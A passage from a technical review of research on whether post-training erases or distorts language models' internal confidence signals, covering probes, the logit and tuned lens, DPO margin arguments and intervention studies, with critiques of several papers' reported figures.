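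Calibration got worse: the ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the prompts for base models contained two worked examples, while those for instruction-tuned models contained instructions. It also does not distinguish distortion from erasure. Two measures can agree closely when both are wrong about the answer, and one can be right when they disagree.

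There is no settled definition of "internal" confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated it from token probabilities, from token probabilities weighted with the help of hidden states, and from the consistency of resampled reasoning steps. The three estimates often disagreed about the same text. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time, and its average internal confidence was 0.61, 0.82 or 0.70, depending on the method. None of the three methods is trained on graded answers, so all of them can be as overconfident as the model's words. Gani and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on another model's reasoning, shifted internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive the wording was.

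### The reported evidence for erasure

In contrast to these findings, one study reports a direct loss. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues examined reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, by reinforcement learning alone, or by fine-tuning alone. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and tested it on a random 20% of the questions.

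Probe accuracy rose in the two models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It fell from 63.2% to 47.2% in a Llama model with fine-tuning only, and from 54.5% to 34.4% in a Qwen model with reinforcement learning only. Yao and colleagues conclude that models trained with only one of these methods lose part of the uncertainty information in their hidden states. Taken at face value, this would be the best evidence in the literature that post-training erases this information.

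The figures do not look like the output of a probe. The paper also reports how often each model answered TriviaQA questions correctly, and the two sets of numbers are almost the same:

| Before → after | Model's accuracy on TriviaQA | Reported probe accuracy | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
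| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 65.6 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 45.4 → 15.5 | 53.9 → 15.5 | 54.6 → 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-distilled version | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 52.8 |

Nine of the ten probe accuracies equal the model's own accuracy to the first decimal place, as they would if the probe predicted "correct" for every question. But even then, the two would typically differ by about half a percentage point, because the test set was a random fifth of the 17,944 questions. Either the split kept the proportion of right answers fixed, or the probe's score covered all the questions, or the task accuracies ended up in the wrong table. The tenth probe accuracy, 53.9%, is close to what a probe would score by always predicting "wrong" for MiMo-7B-Base.

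The low values are the most informative. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "incorrect" would be right 84.5% of the time. A working classifier trained on that data should not score 15.5%, and if it did, reversing its predictions would make it 84.5% accurate.

These numbers therefore give no evidence for or against erasure in the hidden states. They reflect the fact that the models trained by only one method answered fewer questions correctly. Accuracy would have been a problematic measure even with a working probe. When a model goes from 63.2% to 47.2% right, the accuracy of the best constant guess falls from 63.2% to 52.8%, so probe accuracy can drop by ten points with no change in what the hidden states contain. AUROC doesn't have this defect, because any constant guess scores 0.5. One of the five pairs also doesn't compare a model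 before and after training, since Qwen3-32B is a single set of weights that can run with reasoning on or off.

The paper's other results on uncertainty concern outputs. Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the majority answer as the model's confidence. ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-Z1-32B. These changes are compatible with both distortion and erasure. Yao and colleagues note that they worked with released models and could not control the training data, number of steps or settings.

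They also measured how much training changed the weights, though they don't discuss what this implies about erasure. In DeepMath-Zero, the average weight changed by about 0.00004, nearly 300 times less than in GLM-Z1-32B. In the artificial worlds of Li and colleagues, erasing information took very long training with heavy weight decay. Changes as small as DeepMath-Zero's make wholesale erasure less likely, though they can still alter how a model uses its hidden states.

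### Probes for success in matched models

Several groups have used a better measure to compare probe scores across versions of a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.77 in the base version to 0.84 in the Instruct version on MATH, and from 0.67 to 0.78 on GSM8K. It would have fallen if post-training had erased the information the probes use.

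A version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 did worse, with 0.74 and 0.64. It has a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose Instruct version scored 0.85 and 0.77. This looks more like a loss, but the probe reads a reasoning model's state before the model has written the long chain of thought its success depends on.

The same paper contains a control that shows how much this can matter. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for reasoning effort, all of which use the same weights. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 60% at low effort to 84% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. A drop of 0.10 therefore occurred with no training at all. (Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasize a larger fall, from 0.78 to 0.64 on average over three other sets of problems. About four-fifths of that comes from one set with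 30 test problems, of which the model got only two wrong at high effort. On MATH, AUROC did not fall.)

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more signal after post-training. The study probed hidden states just before the answer in matched base and instruction-tuned models. The probe did better on the instruction-tuned version at all four sizes compared, by 0.08 AUROC on average. The 1,500 questions mixed multiple choice with open trivia, so an AUROC over the whole set would partly reflect the difference between the formats. Larger instruction-tuned Qwen models were also more confident in some wrong answers. When a model gave substantial probability to the right answer but began a wrong one, the wrong token's probability stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size, but rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in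 the largest. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also reports a stronger signal in the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, although probes on the base version already averaged 0.95.

#### Following a probe through training

Checkpoints saved during training allow a finer comparison. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The study planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's correct solutions and fitted a new probe at each checkpoint to detect them. For one kind of mistake, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no trend. A probe fitted to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance at the reasoning steps, so the method can detect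 change when it occurs.

The series begins after the model's fine-tuning and preference training, and accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which left little opportunity for erasure. Like Goel and colleagues, Bangera and Gupta probed for faults that researchers had inserted into the text, not for the model's own failures. They also infer that a probe fitted to a base model should work on later checkpoints, but they did not test this, because they fitted a new probe to each checkpoint.

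*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probes a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, including its base version, for information given earlier in the prompt that the model must later recall. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. In a separate run of reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, but the accuracy of newly fitted probes showed no trend. The model had become worse at using information that probes could still decode. This is the pattern that characterizes distortion, though here again the probed information is something other than correctness.

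#### Removing what the output already shows

A higher AUROC after post-training need not mean that the hidden states know more than the output does, because a probe can partly read the model's coming output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for output confidence. His probes predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, that is, how badly it had predicted that token. With $s$ the probe's score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the controls (the highest token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector), he computed the rank correlation between what is left of $s$ and of $\ell$ once $c$ has explained what it can:

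$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \text{corr}\bigl(s - \hat s(c),\; \ell - \hat\ell(c)\bigr)$$

The controls removed an average of 60% of the raw signal across 14 models. The remaining signal was still present after instruction tuning in several sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Mistral 7B.

Carmichael also found that training can destroy such a signal. Among the Pythia models, a family of base models that share one training recipe, those with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended up with almost none of it. Checkpoints show that the signal formed early and then disappeared, even as text prediction kept improving. This happened during pretraining, but it means that the signal might not survive post-training either. Llama 3.1 8B, which is used in many before-and-after comparisons, also had little signal beyond its output confidence, so it is a poor model for testing whether post-training removes hidden information.

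### What a decisive comparison needs

Accuracy is the hardest thing to control. In the earlier worked example, a model gets 90%, 60% and 30% right on three groups of 100 questions, and a confidence that identifies the group has an AUROC of 0.78. Suppose post-training raises the last group to 60%, and the hidden states still identify all three groups perfectly. There are now 210 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which make 18,900 pairs. The right answer comes from an easier group than the wrong one in 7,200 pairs, and the two have equal predicted chances in 10,500:

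$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{7{,}200 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10{,}500}{18{,}900} \approx 0.66$$

AUROC has fallen by 0.12 without any loss of information, because the model has become equally good at two groups on which its accuracy used to differ. Lower accuracy complicates the comparison in another way, because the model may make different kinds of mistakes. For example, Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero got stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning in 15% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA, an error they did not see in its base model.

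A comparison that avoids these problems could go as follows:

1. Take a model family with public checkpoints for the base model and every later stage. Put the same questions to each version in the same plain format with worked examples, then repeat the test on the aligned versions with their chat template.
2. Save the answers of the base and aligned versions, and have both models read both sets. This gives four combinations of answers and hidden states.
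3. Fit a new probe for each combination, choosing the layer and token separately, and compare AUROC on held-out questions.
4. Apply the base model's probe to the aligned model's hidden states without refitting it.
5. Record token probability and stated confidence for the same answers, and check what the probe adds to them.

The second step deals with accuracy. If the aligned model's hidden states rank both models' answers less accurately than the base model's hidden states do, information has been lost. If both models have trouble only with the aligned model's answers, its mistakes are harder to detect, and the hidden states are not the cause. Researchers can also compare the models on questions where they give the same answer, since the label is then the same too.

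The fourth step tests whether the information has moved, and AUROC suits it well. If post-training shifts every hidden state by the same vector $c$, the base probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(h + c) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + w\cdot c$$

A simple shift changes every answer's score by the same amount, which can affect calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. It therefore cannot explain why a probe trained on the base model fails to rank the aligned model's answers.

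The test set also has to be large. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two AUROCs near 0.80 is about 0.04, if the two samples are independent. With 5,000 of each, it is about 0.01. Many published comparisons were too small to detect a partial loss of 0.03.

No study has yet combined these steps for a model's own errors. Laubrock's design comes closest, with matched checkpoints, transferred probes and patching, but it tests for authorship and the truth of statements. Lugoloobi and colleagues probe for a model's own errors, but they don't control for accuracy or transfer the base probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* applies probes from earlier checkpoints to later ones, but to forecast benchmark results during training. Neither compute nor access to checkpoints is the obstacle. Bangera and Gupta estimate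 that their whole study took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, most of them for sampling answers, and the checkpoints they used are free to download.

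## Readings taken layer by layer

If post-training distorts a model's confidence without changing the information behind it, the hidden states should separate right answers from wrong ones up to some layer, and the excess confidence should appear in later layers. Researchers have looked for where it appears by reading off the model's prediction at every layer, mostly with a method called the logit lens.

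### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final output step, which normally reads only the last hidden state, to an earlier layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. For the hidden state $h^{(l)}$ at layer $l$,

$$z^{(l)} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(l)}), \qquad p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}(z^{(l)})$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

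Two numbers summarise each layer's prediction, its entropy $H$ and its top-two margin $M$:

$$H^{(l)} = -\sum_v p^{(l)}_v \ln p^{(l)}_v, \qquad M^{(l)} = z^{(l)}_{(1)} - z^{(l)}_{(2)}$$

Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so entropy can be at most about 10.4 nats. The margin $M$ is the gap between the two highest scores. The top token's probability can be at most $1/(1+e^{-M})$, so a probability of 95% requires a margin of at least $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$.

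The lens works because each layer adds an update to a running vector, which tends to keep all the layers in the same coordinates but doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then show nonsense even though no information had been lost.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found failures of this kind in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens first passes the hidden state through a linear map for that layer, $A_l h + b_l$, trained to reproduce the model's final output. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from the base model LLaMA 13B, a tuned lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna, so fine-tuning had barely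 changed the coordinates.

Both lenses show only what a layer implies about the next token. A hidden state could also encode uncertainty about the coming answer in a direction that hardly affects the token scores, where a probe would find it but a lens would not. A flat lens reading therefore means that no token is ahead yet, but the layer may still contain information about whether the answer will be right.

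### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues make the fullest use of the lens on this question in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five base models with their aligned versions on 22,267 factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The models always gave their most probable answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer with a confidence of 95% or more as a confident error.

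| Model, base → aligned | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
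| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The aligned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models, partly because they gave far more answers, right and wrong, with confidence of 95% or above. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's counts, allows for this. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of such answers wrong. The base models stayed within that limit, while the aligned models' error rates were two to five times the limit.

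The exact multiples are less certain than they look because the paper's tables disagree. Qwen3 8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768 in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 in a breakdown by question set. Mistral 7B's accuracy falls by 11 points in the main comparison but rises from 36% to 48% in the breakdown. Confident errors increase severalfold in both tables.

#### Removing the chat format

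Huang and colleagues also gave three aligned models a plain question-and-answer prompt to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the chat template.

| Model | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With a plain prompt instead of the template, the aligned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Based on the paper's counts, 51% of the increase in Mistral, 34% in Qwen and 15% in Llama remained with the plain prompt, and the rest appeared only with the template. These shares do not support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase. The base models' prompt also included two worked examples, which the plain prompt lacked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who measured ECE on multiple-choice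 questions, attributed a much larger share to training.

The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 3 models from Llama 3.1 8B and released checkpoints for each stage of post-training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The margin at the first answer token also grew at each stage, from 1.26 to 2.02. In a Mistral lineage, the measured number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, mainly because the model had begun to answer in full sentences. Words such as "the" and "official" have many plausible alternatives, so they lower an answer's average probability regardless of how confident the model is in the fact.

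#### Errors that survive resampling

Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a model had confidently answered wrong, and 68.4% of the errors recurred unchanged. This helps explain why the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in aligned ones.

The drop from 0.78 to 0.51 suggests that the information sampling can reveal has been erased, though some of the drop may come from which answers were tested. In a separate test restricted to answers above 95% confidence, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, and such answers leave little disagreement to measure. If the 0.51 comes from a similar group and the 0.78 from all answers, the two figures are not comparable.

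### Where the margin widens

Huang and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the first answer token. In Mistral 7B, the margin stayed at or below 0.3 and entropy stayed above 2 through layer 26 of 32. Within three more layers, the margin passed 4 and entropy fell almost to zero. The top token settled at about the same depth in every group. For the aligned model, it settled on average at layer 28.4 for confident errors and 27.3 for confident correct answers.

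The paper concludes that a confident error gives "no early warning signal" inside the network because the two curves nearly coincide. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, mainly because the researchers selected both groups for final confidence above 95%. This selection makes the ends of the curves match, since it guarantees a final margin of at least 2.9 for a one-token answer. In the earlier layers, the lens detects almost nothing in either group.

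Because of the same selection, the curves do not locate what post-training changed. The base model's rare confident errors show the same late surge, so the curves locate only where a confident prediction becomes visible in either model. An appendix reports that the models already differed at layer 16, halfway through the network, where the aligned model's entropy was 2.7 standard deviations below the base model's. Entropy can be as high as 10.4, so it could fall a long way by the middle of the network and still be above 2.

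*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens on five models and 12 datasets, and found that the chosen token's probability rises along largely the same path across layers whether or not the model is certain. *LayerLens*, a technical report from the University at Buffalo, however, predicted errors slightly better from a score of the shape of each token's path than from the final probability (AUROC 0.815 versus 0.778).

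### Why preference training widens margins

DPO trains a model $\pi$ on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, while a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ serves as a reference. Its loss depends on how much further the model has moved towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}, \qquad L = -\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

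The derivative is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the relevant fact, it can still reduce the loss by scaling up its output scores, which raises the margin and lowers the entropy.

The push weakens quickly, though. At $\beta\Delta = 5$ it is about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength. It also depends on how the data record preferences. If a share $q$ of judges prefers $y_w$ and the data include all their verdicts, the average loss is lowest at

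$$\beta\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is 1.4 for $q = 0.8$. The gap has no finite optimum only when every recorded verdict on a pair agrees, as it must when each pair has a single label. And $\Delta$ compares two written responses from the training data, whereas the margin compares two tokens on a new question. A wider gap in one need not produce a wider gap in the other.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a related theory, which predicts calibrated answers after training with the ordinary next-token loss, including supervised fine-tuning, but gives no reason to expect them after preference training or reinforcement learning. The fourfold rise in confident errors after Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning does not fit this prediction well, although the theory covers only questions that resemble the training data.

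The experiment supports the argument better than the proof does. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes, once with standard DPO and once with a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$ that was lower where the reference model was less certain. After eight passes, the capped version had smaller margins and had made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for standard DPO. Its accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 43.8% for standard DPO.

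The cap did not undo the overconfidence of the starting checkpoint, which had 1,615 confident errors and an ECE of 0.357. After ten passes with the cap, the ECE was 0.363. After a single pass, the two methods differed by only 39 errors.

### Detecting confident errors from the inside

The appendices of *The Alignment Paradox* contain better evidence on erasure than its layer curves do. One compares ways to tell 500 confident errors from 500 confident right answers. These are the AUROC scores for two aligned models:

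| Reading | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Layer at which the top token settles | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Growth of the margin from middle to late layers | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Final margin | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy at the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Even among answers with confidence above 95%, the output probabilities carried some information about which were wrong, but it was of limited practical use. Discarding the fifth of these answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen.

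Another appendix reports results for linear probes fitted to the hidden states from 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors. The table gives the probes' AUROC before and after ten passes of additional DPO.

| Mistral 7B model | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After standard DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
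| After DPO with a cap | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.823 |

A probe at layer 8 already distinguishes confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.74, although the logit lens shows no margin at that layer. This contradicts the claim that these errors give no early warning. The signal is present at layer 8 in a form that the output step cannot decode.

Some of the signal may reflect how hard the questions are. In the breakdown by question set, 72% of the aligned Mistral's confident errors were on PopQA, compared with 50% of its confident correct answers. If the probe's examples had the same mix, a probe that used only the question's source would score about 0.61.

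The first row, which the paper labels "Mistral-7B Base", is almost certainly Mistral-7B-Instruct. The base model made only about a hundred confident errors, so 2,000 could not have come from it. Elsewhere the paper uses the same label for the checkpoint with 1,615 confident errors, which is Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table therefore shows what further preference training does to an already aligned model, and the report still lacks a comparison between a base model and its aligned version.

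Ten passes of DPO cut accuracy from 47.8% to 42.9% and raised confident errors from 1,615 to 2,137, yet no probe's AUROC fell by more than 0.005, well within the reported variation of about 0.01. Output-based detectors did get worse in another of the paper's comparisons, where standard DPO lowered the AUROC of final-layer entropy from 0.686 to 0.615 and that of the answer's probability from 0.612 to 0.564. A stable signal in the hidden states and a weaker one in the output is what we would expect from distortion. However, the two comparisons may not cover the same answers or the same number of passes, so the match is only suggestive.

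The main text cites the probes as evidence that hidden states do not retain the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, but the probes tested only whether the model's answer was wrong. Hidden states could encode that without encoding the correct answer. The rank of the correct answer's first token in the final prediction is more relevant. For confident errors, its median rank was 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 16 or 42 on PopQA. Qwen3 8B, for instance, named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence. The correct answer, Regina, ranked second at layer 16 and fourteenth just before the last layer.

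### Drift in confidence and drift in process

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared a base model directly with its aligned version at each layer. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version on MMLU, keeping only the probabilities of the four options. They then measured how far apart the two models' distributions $p$ and $q$ were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

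$$D(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, $D$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The distributions stayed close at every layer on questions where both versions chose the same option, though the aligned model ended up more confident. The paper calls this confidence drift. When the versions chose different options, the divergence jumped at one intermediate layer, and the paper calls this process drift.

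Some of this contrast follows from the grouping, since two models that give different answers must diverge somewhere. The low divergence in early layers is weak evidence of a shared process, because the lens may produce nearly flat distributions for both models there. The location of the jump is more informative, because it implies that post-training changes some answers well before the last layers. It also implies that a model's confidence in a changed answer cannot be a rescaled version of the base model's confidence.

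Luo and colleagues used this distinction to build a correction called Dual-Align, later renamed DiCal. It fits a temperature for the aligned model on unlabelled questions. Where the base and aligned models follow similar paths through the layers, it matches the aligned model's final probabilities to the base model's. Where the paths split, it instead matches the two models on how evenly the chosen option's score is spread over the layers after the split.

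| Aligned model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Dual-Align | ECE, temperature fitted to graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The layers are used only to choose the temperature. That temperature is a single number applied to all questions, like the one Kadavath and colleagues used, so it cannot repair the process behind any particular answer. Its success shows that most of the calibration error on MMLU was an error of scale, but post-training may also have weakened the ranking.

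### Late sharpening over an earlier signal

*The Confidence Manifold* trained a probe for correctness at every layer of 11 models and compared the probes' weights across layers. The weights had an average similarity of 0.81 within the last 30% of layers and 0.58 within the middle 40%, so the direction that separates right from wrong answers becomes more stable late in the network.

In the eight models with at least a billion parameters, however, the most accurate probe was at 46% to 75% of the depth, mostly before the stable stretch. In Mistral-7B-Instruct it was at layer 23 of 32, several layers before the margin widens in the readings of *The Alignment Paradox*. After layer 25, that model's hidden states spread from about 25 dimensions to more than 80. The paper attributes this expansion, which did not improve the probe, to preparation for the output.

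The two sets of depths are only loosely comparable. *The Confidence Manifold* took its readings at the end of human-written answers, where the model only has to judge what it has just read, while the lens readings come from the point where the model chooses its own first word. The study also has no matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, since all its models under a billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned.

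Much of this evidence fits an account in which a signal forms early and later layers sharpen the prediction. Probes detect errors many layers before the lens shows a confident prediction, and when a base model and its aligned version agree on a question, they differ mainly in their final confidence. The account fits less well for the questions on which the two versions disagree in the work of Luo and colleagues, because there they diverge in the middle of the network. The early drop in entropy in the aligned Mistral also suggests that post-training affects more than the last few layers.

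None of the three papers compares the earlier signal with that of a true base model, so they don't establish whether it is intact. *The Confidence Manifold* shows that aligned models have a signal, and the DPO experiment shows that more preference training need not weaken it. Both results could hold even if the first round of post-training had removed part of the base model's signal.

Late layers can also reduce overconfidence. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the logit lens to measure accuracy and ECE at each layer of several open models. In Microsoft's Phi-2, accuracy on the humanities questions in MMLU levelled off at about layer 26. ECE rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell again by layer 31 with almost no change in accuracy, so the last layers were correcting overconfidence that had arisen just before them. The curves in *The Alignment Paradox* could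 not have shown such a correction, because they include only answers that were still above 95% at the last layer. Post-training might therefore produce overconfidence by weakening a late correction as well as by raising confidence in the late layers, and either change could leave the earlier layers unchanged.

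## Interventions on the confidence a model states

Probes and layer readings can show that a hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it states a confidence. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the stated confidence changes.

### Why a probe cannot show that a model uses a signal

Suppose the later layers multiply the hidden state $h$ by weights $u$, and the result decides how high a confidence the model states. A probe with different weights $w$ may predict correctness very well from the same hidden state. If a researcher moves the hidden state a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's direction, the result becomes

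$$u\cdot(h+\alpha w) = u\cdot h + \alpha\,(u\cdot w)$$

When $u\cdot w$ is zero, the stated confidence stays the same, however accurate the probe is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports cases like this in a real model. Probes could predict correctness and stated confidence from the hidden states at many prompt tokens, including some where changing the hidden state did not affect the stated confidence.

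Researchers mainly use five kinds of intervention:

| Method | What the researcher does | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to a hidden state | Later layers respond to that direction |
| Ablation | Replaces a hidden state, or one component's output, with an average over many prompts | The model relies on what was there |
| Patching | Spoils part of the input, then restores one hidden state from the normal run | That hidden state is enough to bring back some of the behaviour |
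| Swapping | Copies a hidden state from one question into another | The hidden state carries the property in which the two questions differ |
| Attention blocking | Stops one token from reading another | Information travels between those tokens |

An ablation with no effect does not prove that a hidden state is unimportant, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering can make a hidden state seem more important than it is, because a large change may move the state outside the range the model normally produces. An intervention that lowers confidence equally on right and wrong answers, as in the earlier example of Model B, shows that confidence can be changed but not that the hidden state carries information about correctness.

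### Confidence stored after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model with 62 layers. They showed it a trivia question with its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model could compute the rating at the end of the prompt, after reading the request, or compute it as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later.

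Intervening at the line break just after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because the request for a rating comes later. The model's processing at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so any confidence represented at the line break cannot be a response to the request. However, the prompt begins by introducing an answer the model gave earlier, which might signal that some kind of review will follow. The researchers intervened at the line break, at the colon that ends the prompt, and, as a control, at the token after the line break.

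| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24% recovery at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping | Peak at layer 26 | Same pattern in later layers | No effect |

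The steering vector was the average hidden state of 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average for 25 rated "No chance". Adding this vector at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them.

For patching, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the original confidence $c$ came back:

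$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The nearly full recovery at the final colon is unsurprising because the model converts that token's last hidden state directly into the rating. The partial recovery at the line break, several layers earlier, is better evidence that the model stores its confidence there.

However, the line break might merely hold the content of the answer. To test this, the researchers copied the line break's hidden state between questions of similar length, leaving the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. A hidden state from a low-rated answer lowered the confidence in a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the confidence in a low-rated one. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between answers with similar ratings.

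To trace the route, they used a shorter prompt in which the model gives its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22–28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30–36, compared with about 10% for a control. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The confidence therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the full prompt, blocking the last step had no effect, perhaps because the more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon can relay the information.

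Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept the hidden states within the natural range, but this is true only of the weaker steering. After the stronger steering, the hidden state at the line break had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the original, whereas hidden states from different questions normally have a similarity of at least 0.998 with each other. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the change in ratings, because the hidden state at the control token moved about as far without changing them.

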